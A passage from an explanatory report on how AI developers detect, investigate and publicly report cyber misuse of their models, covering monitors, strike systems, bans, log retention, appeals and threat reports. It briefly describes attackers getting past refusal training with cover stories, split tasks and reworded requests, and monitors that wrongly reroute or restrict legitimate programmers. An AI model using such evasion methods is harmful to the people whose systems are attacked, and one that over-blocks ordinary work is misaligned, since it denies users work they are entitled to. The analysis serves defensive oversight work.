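|---|---|---|
| Developer | Content of requests, changes of task or tool, patterns across customers | Monitor for misuse, warn the owner quickly, offer spending limits on every key |
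| Cloud platform | Sign-ups, billing, newly activated services | Check accounts before granting credits, hold extreme spending, send misuse reports to the developer |
| Business customer | Which staff, programs, addresses and targets are legitimate | Use a separate key for each program, restrict and cap it, compare logs with bills, replace keys after a break-in |

On a cloud platform, these duties can go undone because the developer may not know who the customer is and the platform may not recognise an attack in the prompts. Their contract should state who reads the traffic, who contacts the customer and how soon. Customers also need to check what the platform records. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on deployed models, notes that Google's cloud always logs administrative changes but requires customers to turn on its data-access logs.

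Investigations also depend on how long developers keep records. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and keeps none for some approved customers. The hacktivist campaign lasted about a month, so if an investigator discovered a similar campaign at its end, the earliest records would be about to expire. Longer retention would help investigators but would expose more of every customer's private work, so a reasonable compromise is to keep records longer only after an alert.

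Spending limits are the least intrusive of these measures, because they don't require anyone to read a prompt. The team with the $82,000 bill argued that cloud providers should stop such obvious jumps in spending, but an automatic stop could shut down an honest company on the day its product becomes popular. Platforms could set a default cap at several times the customer's normal spending and let the customer raise it in advance. That would have limited the team's loss to a small fraction of $82,000, though it would occasionally interrupt service for customers who forgot to raise the cap.

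## Investigating an alert and acting on it

Suppose a monitor flags a session in which a customer's coding agent has tried a list of passwords on a logistics company's mail server and logged in with one of them. The person running the agent may be a criminal, a penetration tester under contract, or someone using a stolen API key. An investigator has to find out who it is, trace the rest of the campaign and stop any harm, possibly within hours. GTG-1002's agents took two to six hours to steal data from one database.

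### From the alert to the campaign

The investigator should save the evidence first, because logs expire. OpenAI can keep API logs beyond the usual 30 days if reasonably necessary to protect others from harm. A US agency can also ask a developer to preserve data for 90 days. Anthropic says such a request doesn't by itself require the company to disclose anything. The saved file should hold the commands, their output, the account data and a dated note of each decision, so somebody else can later review a ban.

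The next step is to confirm the break-in. A list of mailboxes returned by the server would show that the login worked, but the agent's claim of success isn't enough. Establishing whether the logistics company agreed to the test is harder. The investigator can check whether the customer has trusted access and has registered this target. Asking the customer directly settles many cases, but it also warns a guilty customer about the investigation.

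OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company investigates flagged sessions of its coding agent, Codex. These sessions get deeper automated analysis, and people review certain high-risk cases. The process separately assesses how much harm the account's activity could do and what the user seems to intend. OpenAI also uses strikes to track each account's risk over time, because it concluded that serious cyber risk is best assessed by campaign rather than by single action.

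If the alert holds up, the investigator searches other accounts for distinctive clues, such as the address of the attacker's server. Some evidence may be outside the developer's systems. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a propaganda example. Investigators began with a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and found its output on X. Other X accounts had reposted some of that output and were also spreading false claims of a ChatGPT data breach. Accounts from both groups had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other, and every account that quoted it appeared to be fake. OpenAI judged that the two groups were likely part of one network. It also found images in common with an older operation but decided they were not enough to establish a connection.

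The investigator also has to judge what the attacker can do next. If an account is still collecting employees' names, the investigator has time for more checks. In the example, the agent already has a working password and could start copying mail at any moment, so the developer should at least block further actions against that server while the investigation continues.

### Mild and severe responses

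Developers can choose from a range of actions, most of which they can reverse.

| Action | Effect on an attacker | Cost to an innocent customer |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one request | Loses one step, but can rephrase it | A brief interruption |
| Hold the reply for a slower check | Loses some time | A delay |
| Route requests to a weaker model | Can continue with less capable help | Worse work, perhaps without knowing why |
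| Demand identity verification | Must lie, steal an identity or leave | Loss of privacy and a wait for approval |
| Suspend access | Must wait or open another account | Days without the service |
| Ban the account | Must open another account or change supplier | Loss of the service unless an appeal succeeds |

The evidence for a ban should be much stronger than the evidence for a refusal. OpenAI says it considers the severity of a violation, legal requirements and past violations. Google's *Additional usage policies* allow it to close a customer's access to other Google services as well for serious violations of its Gemini rules, so a mistake there could be unusually harmful.

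An account that serves many people needs a narrower response. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers its specialist cyber models, asks business customers to attach a separate identifier to each end user's requests. If one user looks suspicious, OpenAI can cut off that user after warnings and human review. Without identifiers, it may cut off the whole organisation. In the logistics case, an identifier could let the developer stop one attacker without shutting down an app with thousands of honest users.

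### GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyber risk. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but couldn't rule it out. Logged-in users got the full model by default. If OpenAI's monitors detected suspicious activity, it sent requests to the less capable GPT-5.2 instead. Users who often did high-risk security work had to verify their identity to keep full access.

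On OpenAI's own test set, the monitor caught 88.8% of the model responses it was supposed to catch, but its precision was only 24.1%, so about three in four flagged responses were false alarms. For user prompts, it caught 77.8%, with a precision of 37.1%. OpenAI had filled the set with borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so these figures don't describe ordinary traffic. Still, OpenAI listed limited precision among the remaining risks, because false alarms add to the review queue and can delay the detection of real attackers.

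Some users noticed the switch before OpenAI told them about it. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a subscriber posted a log from 12 February in which GPT-5.2 had answered instead of the model they had chosen. The subscriber later wrote that the problem had returned even after identity verification. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* states that an alpha version of the command-line tool displayed a notice and that other versions would do so within days.

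Silent blocks mostly went unnoticed by customers who had no reason to check the log, and who therefore couldn't report mistakes. Visible blocks do help attackers learn what triggers the monitor, which is an argument for silence. But the log recorded which model had answered, so any attacker who checked it could detect the block anyway.

*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post for Codex users, reports that programmers filed dozens of complaints on the project's public issue tracker between February and April. Some of the affected work, such as login code, network protocols and browser cookies, at least resembled parts of an attack, but one person had been rearranging a user interface and another was preparing a machine-learning model for a competition. These are users' own accounts of their work. OpenAI published no overall error rate, saying only that it expected the measures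 to affect "a very small portion of traffic".

Much of the frustration came from OpenAI applying the penalty to whole accounts. After repeated flags, it could reroute everything a customer did, including harmless work. In a hypothetical strike system, three false flags on different days within 20 working days trigger such a restriction. A programmer with a 0.1% chance of a false flag each day has about a one in a million chance of being restricted. For someone who writes login software and has a 10% chance of a false flag each day, the chance of being restricted is 32%. A strike system can therefore look very accurate on average and still restrict a large share of the people whose jobs resemble hacking.

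OpenAI said it planned to move to request-level checks "in most cases", which would affect only the suspicious request. This is fairer to innocent customers but gives up some of the protection against distributed attacks, because detecting them requires combining evidence from separate requests. The system OpenAI later described for GPT-5.6 is a compromise. It holds a suspicious request for an extra check, and the customer can choose to retry with a faster, less capable model instead of being switched silently. After an account makes many risky requests, OpenAI may still check all of its requests for a while, including those unrelated to security.

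That is an improvement, but account-level flags still caused problems. Vaughan wrote in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (August 2026) that one flag could affect later, unrelated sessions and that logging out didn't clear it. Some wrongly flagged users also couldn't complete the verification that was supposed to restore their access. Request-level checks are the better response to weak evidence. A developer should restrict the whole account only when the combined evidence would convince a human reviewer.

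### Banning now or watching longer

If the developer bans the known accounts immediately, it stops them, but the attackers learn that they have been noticed. They may then abandon the server address or phrase that would have exposed their other accounts. If the developer watches for longer, it may uncover the whole campaign, but the attackers can use the developer's model to hurt more victims in the meantime.

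Suppose a group runs ten accounts, an investigator knows about two, and each account breaks into one company every ten days on average. If the developer bans the two immediately and takes ten days to find the rest, the other eight cause about eight break-ins. If it instead leaves the two active for a day to watch them, finds all ten and bans them together, the total is about one. If the day of watching reveals nothing new and the other eight still run for ten days, the total is about 8.2. On these numbers, watching for a day reduces the expected number of break-ins if it has even a one in four chance of exposing one more account.

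The calculation overstates the value of watching. It counts all victims the same, but the investigator may know which company is about to lose its customers' records. It also assumes that watching is the only way to find the other accounts. An investigator can search stored records just as well after a ban, and the ban may expose new accounts if the banned users sign up again within hours and resume the same work. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it identified them.

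By default, the developer should therefore stop an attack that is already reaching a victim. Watching is easier to justify while the attackers are still preparing, or if the developer can refuse the harmful steps and leave the account open. Even then, somebody senior should set a time limit measured in hours, and an investigator should be ready to cut off access immediately. In the logistics case, one reasonable response is to block the agent's access to mail, warn the company and spend the next few hours tracing the server address.

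### Whose prompts investigators can read

None of this work is possible without records. The main developers' terms in November 2026 differed by product and contract.

| Service | Default storage of prompts and replies | What a special contract can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API, most models | Up to 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged | Zero retention |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | 30 days, longer if flagged | Zero retention on Fable for eligible companies, as a temporary measure |
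| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for law and safety | Zero retention for approved customers |
| Gemini API | 55 days | No exemption listed |
| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Suspicious prompts only, up to 90 days | No prompt logging by default under a master agreement |
| Google Cloud, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Up to 30 days, in the customer's environment | No human review by default under a master agreement |
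| Google Cloud, Fable, Mythos and recent GPT models | Up to 30 days | Zero retention if the model's developer approves |

Under zero retention, the developer discards prompts and replies after processing them. It can still screen each request as it arrives, but an investigator who learns of a campaign a week later has no text to search. Anthropic keeps safety classifier scores for up to seven years when it flags a chat, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Old scores may help investigators identify a repeat offender, but they can't replace the transcript.

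When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it tightened its terms to require 30 days of conversation storage on every platform, even for organisations that had zero-retention agreements (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*). By default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can get access in certain circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter.

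Banks, law firms and healthcare providers objected because they had promised their own clients confidentiality or had to follow strict data rules. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models. OpenAI saw an opportunity and in August announced Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests while the customer controls the storage or the encryption keys. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. Customers can share more if they want to appeal or support an investigation.

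Anthropic changed course less than two weeks later. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar design, with logs in the customer's cloud account. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic, and alerts go straight to the customer's security team without requiring review by Anthropic's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible companies can use Fable with zero retention for internal applications. Under *Covered Models*, Anthropic can withdraw this option in response to misuse.

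These designs work well when a bank's key has been stolen, because the bank's staff can recognise unauthorised work better than the developer can. They are weaker when the customer's employees are responsible, because the suspects may have access to the evidence. They also make it harder to trace a campaign across customers. Neither announcement says whether an investigator could have the automated system search all the private logs for a server address found in another case. Without such a search, one attacker using keys stolen from five banks could appear as five separate alerts, each seen by a different security team.

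OpenAI can also make certain models ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk. Under this power, which it calls Safety Retention, it can store and read the content that its classifiers flag. It has to notify the customer in writing beforehand, so a dishonest customer could move its work elsewhere before the storage began.

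Google can have staff review flagged prompts from customers who accepted its online terms, but customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. This exemption applies even to Google's more permissive cyber model. Google probably knows these customers better, which reduces the risk of deliberate misuse but not of theft.

### Warning victims and sharing evidence

The logistics company needs to know quickly which server the attackers entered, which account they used, when they did it and what they took. The developer should separate what the returned output confirms from what the agent only claimed. It should use a security contact it finds independently, because the attackers may be reading the company's mail. A warning from an unfamiliar AI company can look like a scam, so it may be better for a national cybersecurity agency to deliver it. If the warning includes a way to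 reply, the victim can use its logs to help fill gaps in the developer's transcript.

The victims of a campaign may include the owner of a stolen key and the people whose records the attackers copied. The developer usually can't contact those people itself, but it can tell the company that holds their records. It should not wait until it has identified the attackers, since a company can change a stolen password without knowing who stole it.

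The threshold for going to the police is less clear. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* reports that a small trained team at OpenAI reviews the conversations of users who plan to hurt others and may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. An attack on a hospital's computers might meet that standard, but most data thefts would not. Developers need a separate rule for intrusions, such as contacting the authorities whenever an attacker has confirmed access to a victim's network.

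Other developers may have evidence of the parts of a campaign that one developer can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI said it was publishing its findings partly because attackers use several models. Publication takes time, so investigators at different developers need to contact each other directly during a live attack. The Frontier Model Forum can help, but OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex mentions it only as a place to develop a shared understanding of cyber threats and good practice. That understanding is useful for designing monitors but won't stop an attack in progress.

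Developers have reasons not to share information about misuse with each other. Customer contracts and privacy law restrict what they can disclose about a person, and competing companies that agreed to refuse the same customers could face questions under competition law. A developer may also be reluctant to show a rival where its safeguards failed. Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by sharing indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as a server address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. The recipient can search its own traffic for them and reach its own conclusion. A shared list of banned customers would be much riskier, because one company's mistake could exclude somebody from every major model.

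### Appeals and wrongful bans

Anthropic's published appeal figures cover all its bans, not only those in cyber cases. In the second half of 2025, it received about 52,000 appeals and overturned about 1,700 bans, equal to 3.3% of the appeals. A year earlier, it received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, or 4.2% (Anthropic, 2025).

These percentages don't measure how often bans are wrong, because the company judges its own decisions and many people never appeal. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, and the 1,500 reversals were about 0.14% of that total. But if all bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were reversed, about 46,000 would have been mistakes. The true number is probably lower, since innocent people have more reason to appeal. A review of randomly chosen bans, including uncontested ones, would give a better estimate.

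Customers can't easily write an appeal if they don't know what they are accused of. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that the warning didn't say what activity had triggered it. The customer said their only unusual project was a tool for editing web pages. Telling customers the date and general type of activity would let honest ones respond and would reveal little about the detection rules.

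Appeals from customers with trusted access, or from companies whose products have stopped working, should also go to a person within hours. Access restrictions on OpenAI's cyber models appear to last seven days, since OpenAI tells customers who need access sooner to contact support. A security team responding to a break-in can't wait that long. These appeals are harder to judge under zero retention because the customer has to supply the disputed text, and the developer may have no copy to compare it with.

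### Returning attackers and better monitors

People can continue to misuse AI after a ban closes their account. OpenAI acknowledged with GPT-5.3-Codex that its controls might not recognise banned users who returned under new identities. The propaganda operators described in its June report had prepared for enforcement on Facebook by creating backup accounts and keeping their activity separate. Other banned users may switch to a rival's model or run an open-weight one.

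The time it takes to recognise a returning attacker matters more than the number of bans. Suppose opening a new account takes an hour. If the developer needs five days to find each replacement, the attacker can work 99% of the time. If the developer needs two hours, that falls to 67%, and the attacker also has to keep finding new payment cards and phone numbers. Investigators should therefore record habits that survive a change of account, such as unusual instructions to the agent, and search for them in the weeks after a ban. They should look more closely at any account that matches, but ban it only if they find separate evidence of misuse.

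The last step before closing the case is to improve the monitors. The most useful examples are sessions that the monitor wrongly cleared and investigators later traced from another account. OpenAI's red-teamers found 132 exchanges that the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor should have blocked, and the company kept these as a test for later versions. Developers should also include the false alarms. If they add only the attacks, each update may make the monitor more likely to flag login code and cookies, which would lock the same programmers out again.

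## What a public report on misuse should disclose

After closing a case, a developer has to decide how much of it to make public. Customers, possible victims and rival developers can't see its logs, so they rely on what it publishes to judge whether the same attackers may have reached them and whether the developer's safeguards work.

### Threat reports, enforcement statistics and system cards

A threat report describes what attackers have managed to do with a company's models, using cases the company picks. Anthropic warns that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse". The cases in OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, instead illustrate how attackers "typically use AI" together with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Readers can't check either description without knowing how many cases each company left out.

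The choice of cases can give readers a false picture of misuse. OpenAI's February and June 2026 reports were about scams, influence operations and the targeting of US officials. OpenAI then published *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October. None of the four has a case of someone breaking into a network, while Anthropic's September report has many. A reader who treated these reports as representative samples might wrongly conclude that hackers had abandoned ChatGPT for Claude. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported that one attacker had used both companies' coding agents to breach 14 companies.

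Enforcement statistics measure how often a company acted. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists reports of child abuse material and government requests for user data, including 620 requests in the same six months for data other than conversation content. It gives no total for bans or appeals.

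OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* also shows the outcomes of such requests for the previous half-year. The company received 224 requests and disclosed data in response to 146 of them, covering 307 accounts. This format is good because it separates what the authorities asked for from what they got. But it reveals almost nothing about how many customers attack computers, since the requests may concern any crime.

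System cards answer the question of how well the safeguards held in tests before release. They can't show what attackers did afterwards.

The three documents are also hard to combine. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 tests that model's classifiers, the cyber cases in its September report involved other models, and its ban total isn't broken down by model or type of misuse. Nobody outside the company can compare a safeguard's test results with its performance against real attackers. Using the same names for models, safeguards and types of misuse in all three documents would take little work and would partly fix this.

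### Recent reports compared

Google's threat reports draw on a wider range of sources than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. According to CyberInsider, the September 2026 edition used Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, Google's tracking of known groups and its platform defences. The table compares Google's 2026 reports with two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

| Point | Anthropic on GTG-1002, November 2025 | Anthropic, September 2026, cyber cases | OpenAI, June 2026 | Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026 |
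|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | One case, presented as the first of its kind | Most notable cases, not typical ones | Two influence campaigns about AI and technology policy | Cases from break-ins, tracking of groups and Google's platforms |
| Models | Claude Code; no model version | Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | ChatGPT; no model version | Gemini and other companies' tools |
| First misuse | No date | A season or a duration in some cases | No date; related posts on X from late 2025 | One break-in dated to a quarter |
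| Detection | Mid-September 2025 | No dates | No date | Varies with the source of the case |
| How found | Sustained activity triggered detection | No explanation | No explanation | One system found through an attacker's server |
| Accounts | No number | No totals | Two clusters; no number | Google disabled accounts in several campaigns |
| Victims | About 30 targets, a handful of break-ins | Mostly unnamed; sectors and some counts | Intended audiences and some harassed critics | Sectors and countries in some cases |
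| Indicators | None in public | Addresses, domains or malware names for most groups | Screenshots and hashtags | Names of malware, such as HONESTCUE |
| Safeguards that failed | Refusal training, through a cover story and split tasks | Not identified | Not identified; one refusal reported | A victim's exposed access token in one case |
| What changed | Better classifiers; early detection in development | Bans and unspecified new monitoring | Bans | Lessons passed to model safety and security teams |

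Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives the dates of both the first misuse and its detection for any of these cases, so readers can't work out how long the attackers went unnoticed. The row on failed safeguards has almost as little information, which makes it hard for other developers to know what to test on their own products.

Anthropic discloses more in the propaganda part of its September report. It says it found a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from an outside group, All Eyes on Wagner, and that a single operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. It also describes how a group working on elections in Malaysia got past refusals by negotiating milder wording for the same task. If Anthropic can publish these details about propagandists, it could probably publish similar ones about at least some hackers.

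OpenAI is careful about the limits of its evidence. Its main source on a romance scam that may have defrauded hundreds of people a month was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and it says it couldn't verify their claims. Outside evidence can help in such cases. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study of phishing, investigators linked ChatGPT accounts to groups that two security firms had already described. An email address used to register one account had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

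Google can describe an attack from the victim's side whichever model the attacker used, but a reader who wants to judge Gemini's safeguards has to pick out the cases that involved Gemini. One is HONESTCUE, which Google reported in February. This malware experimentally prompts Gemini to write code for the next stage of an infection. In another case, an attacker got into a company's cloud through an exposed token and switched on its AI services. SecurityBrief reports that Google fed such observations back into its model safety systems, but an outsider can't tell from this what those systems now do differently.

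### The dispute over GTG-1002

Security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic's November 2025 report contained no indicators of compromise and described off-the-shelf techniques for which detections already existed. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there’s nothing in the report," he wrote, as quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. A consultant rated it "90% Flex 10% Value" in a quote published in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

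Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted much more detail. She asked which tasks AI had accelerated compared with ordinary tools, where the model had made things up, and how often people had to step in. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered doubts about the 90% figure. BleepingComputer sent Anthropic technical questions and got no answer.

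Beaumont's two complaints partly conflict. If existing products already detect the attackers' tools, publishing fingerprints of those tools would have added little. Publishing the addresses of the attackers' own servers would have helped more, because any company could have searched its logs for them and learned whether it was one of the roughly 30 targets.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. This is a reasonable way to protect organisations with those agreements, but it doesn't help a small company without one, or anyone trying to check Anthropic's account.

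Klein also gave the reporter details missing from the report. He said that people had built the framework, and that this was the hardest part of the operation. He thought the work would have taken a team of about ten without AI. The evidence for a link to China included overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known groups, targets that suited Chinese intelligence, and activity that kept to office hours and stopped for weekends and a Chinese holiday. He held some evidence back, but since he was willing to give these points to a journalist, it is hard to see why the report left them out.

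The coverage also shows how easily readers confuse targets with victims. CyberScoop opened its article by saying that Anthropic claimed at least 30 breaches, but Anthropic had claimed about 30 targets and a handful of successful break-ins. A breakdown of organisations by how far the attackers got would have made this mistake less likely.

Anthropic's September 2026 report answers some of this. It publishes attackers' network addresses, domains and Telegram group identifiers for most of its cyber groups, and it describes their automated workflows stage by stage, including where people intervened. For a hacktivist campaign, it counts 42 organisations tracked as targets, at least 14 that the attacker got into, and an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of stolen databases. These figures are far more useful than "a handful". But the cyber section adds no indicators for GTG-1002 and no evidence for the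 80 to 90% figure. It also doesn't show how often the agents failed, which was one of Easterly's main questions.

### Why counts need denominators

Suppose a developer bans 400 accounts for cyber misuse in one half-year and 800 in the next. At least four explanations fit.

| Situation | Active accounts | Accounts misusing the model | Share caught | Mistaken bans | Total bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
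| First half-year | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 40% | 0 | 400 |
| More misuse | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 40% | 0 | 800 |
| Better detection | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 80% | 0 | 800 |
| More users | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 40% | 0 | 800 |
| More mistakes | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 800 |

If a report gives the total number of accounts, readers can tell whether bans doubled because there were more users. In that case, bans stay at 400 per million accounts. If the cause was more misuse, better detection or more mistaken bans, they double to 800 per million. A review of randomly chosen bans would show how often bans are mistaken. To tell more misuse from better detection, readers need an estimate of recall, the share of misuse that the developer detects.

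Developers can't measure recall directly, since they don't know about the attackers they missed, but they can estimate it roughly from the campaigns that outsiders discover. Suppose security firms and victims independently find 50 campaigns that used a developer's model, and the developer had already detected 20 of them. Its estimated recall is 40%. With only 50 campaigns, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%, so a modest improvement from one half-year to the next would be hard to distinguish from chance. The estimate is also too high if outsiders and the developer both tend to notice the same noisy attackers. Red-team campaigns run secretly against the live monitors give a second estimate, and rough agreement between the two would be reassuring.

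Anthropic's figures have this problem on a larger scale. Its bans rose from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 to 1.45 million in the second half, and then increased almost eightfold to 11.4 million. The page has no usage total and no breakdown of bans by reason. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported country among the grounds for a ban, so many of the 11.4 million accounts may have been banned for reasons unrelated to misuse of the model.

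The definition may also have changed. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) referred only to violations of the usage policy. The description in the January 2026 edition also covers breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions. The new wording could describe the same count more clearly, or the count could now include more kinds of violation. Anthropic could settle this by stating which is true.

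Cyber misuse is probably a tiny part of these totals. Anthropic's study of accounts banned for cyber misuse covered 832 accounts from roughly the period when the company banned two million accounts for all reasons. The 832 were only some of the cyber bans, but even ten times as many would be about 0.4% of all bans, so the number of attackers could double without visibly changing the total.

Accounts are a poor unit for counting misuse because one person can hold 29 of them. OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024, when it began its threat reports, and October 2025. Anthropic's count of millions of accounts can't be compared with OpenAI's count of dozens of networks. Reporting the number of both accounts and campaigns would help, along with a rule for deciding when two clusters of accounts belong to the same campaign. Even then, two developers may both count the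 same attacker, as could have happened with the hacker who used both Claude and Codex.

### A minimum set of fields

Investigators spend time on every field in a report, so each field should help someone make a decision. The fields below are few enough to complete for every serious case or once per reporting period.

| Field | Decision it supports |
|---|---|
| How the company chose the cases, and how many it left out | Whether to generalise from them |
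| Models and products used | Which products need stricter access or more testing |
| Dates of first known misuse, first alert, last ban and warnings to victims | Whether the developer reacts fast enough to be trusted with a more capable model |
| How the company found each campaign, and the share that outsiders found | Whether to rely on its monitors or put more money into outside reporting |
| Campaigns, accounts and total usage, with a recall estimate | Whether misuse is growing |
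| Organisations targeted, entered and robbed, by sector | Whether a similar organisation should search its own systems |
| Indicators of compromise, or how to request them | What to search for |
| Safeguards that failed and safeguards that worked | What other developers should test |
| Changes made, with a test result | Whether the same method would still work |
| Wrongful bans, from appeals and from a random review | Whether the thresholds are too strict |
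| Known gaps in what the company can see | Where other investigators should look |

Time to detection is probably the most valuable field and the easiest to misread. One of the intruders in Anthropic's September report went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so developers should report times in hours where they can. They should also give the slowest case as well as the median. If five campaigns lasted 1, 2, 2, 3 and 40 days before the first alert, the median is two days and the mean is 9.6, and a reader given only those two figures wouldn't know that one campaign went 40 days without an alert.

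The start date of a misuse campaign is often uncertain. A developer that keeps logs for 30 days can't see earlier misuse, so if the activity goes back to the oldest logs, it should report a detection time of "at least 30 days". Undetected campaigns have no detection time, so a developer that gets better at finding old ones will report longer times than before. Readers should therefore consider detection time together with estimated recall, or they may punish a company for searching harder.

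The share of campaigns found by outsiders is also ambiguous. A high share may mean that the monitors are weak, or that the company has good relations with researchers who send it tips. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which the law requires, already distinguishes proactive detection from user reports, so dividing cyber campaigns in a similar way shouldn't require a new system. It would also help to separate the outside discoveries that the developer had already detected from those it had missed.

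Anthropic reversed 10.6% of appealed bans in the first half of 2026, up from 3.3% in the previous half-year. It may have made more mistakes or become more willing to admit them. A single bug can also cause many wrongful bans at once. On OpenAI's forum, rvarella's post *Account Deactivated* asked about reports of a bug that had closed accounts, and a reply confirmed that "a known issue" had led to some incorrect deactivations. Accounts that a company restores on its own initiative after such a bug should count as wrongful bans too.

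Appeals miss the people who never file one, so the table also includes a random review of bans. If reviewers examined 1,000 bans and found 20 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 2%, give or take about one percentage point. At that rate, 11.4 million bans would include about 228,000 mistakes, more than five times the number Anthropic reversed. The review should sample cyber bans separately, because mistakes about customers' countries are weak evidence of how often the company confuses defenders with attackers.

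Developers will least want to fill in the field for known gaps, which include traffic they don't store, customers they know only through a cloud platform or reseller, and steps that attackers run on other models. In its work on propaganda, Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see what happens once an operation goes live and depends on outside research after that. Stating this limit lets social media companies and journalists know which part of the investigation falls to them, and it doesn't weaken the findings.

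### Reasons to withhold

Attackers read threat reports. A table of recall for each type of attack would show them which types are most likely to go undetected, and the exact prompt that beat a safeguard would help them until the developer fixed it. Developers can avoid most of this risk by publishing a single recall figure for all cyber misuse after a delay of some months, and by describing a failed safeguard only after fixing it. They can share the prompts with other developers in confidence.

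This argument doesn't apply to dates or totals. Anthropic's September report includes diagrams of how attackers organised their research into new software flaws, and Anthropic itself thinks such workflows can spread to anyone motivated to use them. The date of the first alert would teach an attacker very little by comparison. A company that publishes the workflow but leaves out the date may be protecting its reputation more than its customers.

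Indicators lose value when attackers see them in public and change servers. Sharing them confidentially first gives defenders time to search their systems, and publishing them afterwards reaches everyone else. Anthropic did something similar for a network of about 70 fake news sites, publishing a representative sample and making the full list available separately. For a network intrusion, waiting a few weeks between private and public release might be enough. The case for never publishing is weaker, since an address the attackers have abandoned can still show a company that it was breached months earlier.

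Victims have more to lose from disclosure, because publicity can help an extortionist who threatens to leak stolen data, and it may attract other attackers before the victim has repaired the damage. People in a small industry may recognise even an unnamed company from its product and region, so broad categories such as "manufacturer, Europe" are safer. But secrecy can also hurt a victim's customers. One intruder in the September report took data belonging to roughly 200 organisations that were customers of a single software provider, and those organisations needed a private warning whether or not the provider wanted publicity.

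A report can aggregate its counts too much. Anthropic reports US national security requests once a year, after a one-year delay, and gives the 2024 number only as a band of 0 to 99. A band that wide would make a count of serious cyber campaigns useless, since a developer may have only a few dozen. Bands of five would usually protect a victim's identity and still show a large change.

An open investigation is a good reason to delay disclosure. SC Media noted after the GTG-1002 disclosure that victims may need to finish their own inquiries before they speak and that governments coordinate before publicly blaming anyone. Anthropic took about two months from detection to publication. But a temporary delay can become permanent. To prevent that, a developer could set a limit of, say, 90 days, require a named senior person to approve any extension, and state in each report how many cases it is holding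 back.

A public report should protect the privacy of customers, of strangers whose data appears in prompts and, to some degree, of suspects. OpenAI blacked out details in the scammers' documents it reproduced. In one case, Anthropic's September report disclosed more than it needed to, giving the region and field of study of two suspected student hackers and naming a company where one of them was interviewing for a job. Such details support the attribution, but they may lead readers to the wrong student. The developer can share them privately with the authorities and the affected companies, while the public report gives the grounds for the attribution and the developer's confidence in it.

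Under all of these compromises, the public has to trust that the published version matches the private one. Embedded assessors could check this without publishing anything sensitive. They would take a random sample of closed cases, compare the published dates, counts and reasons for each omission with the files, and report how many were wrong.

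## What the law requires developers to report

Threat reports are voluntary, but three US states and the European Union now require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents. California acted first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Legislators in New York and Illinois then copied much of its wording, including the definition of a reportable incident.

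The full texts are in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet them. Signing the code is optional, and developers may show compliance with the Act in other ways.

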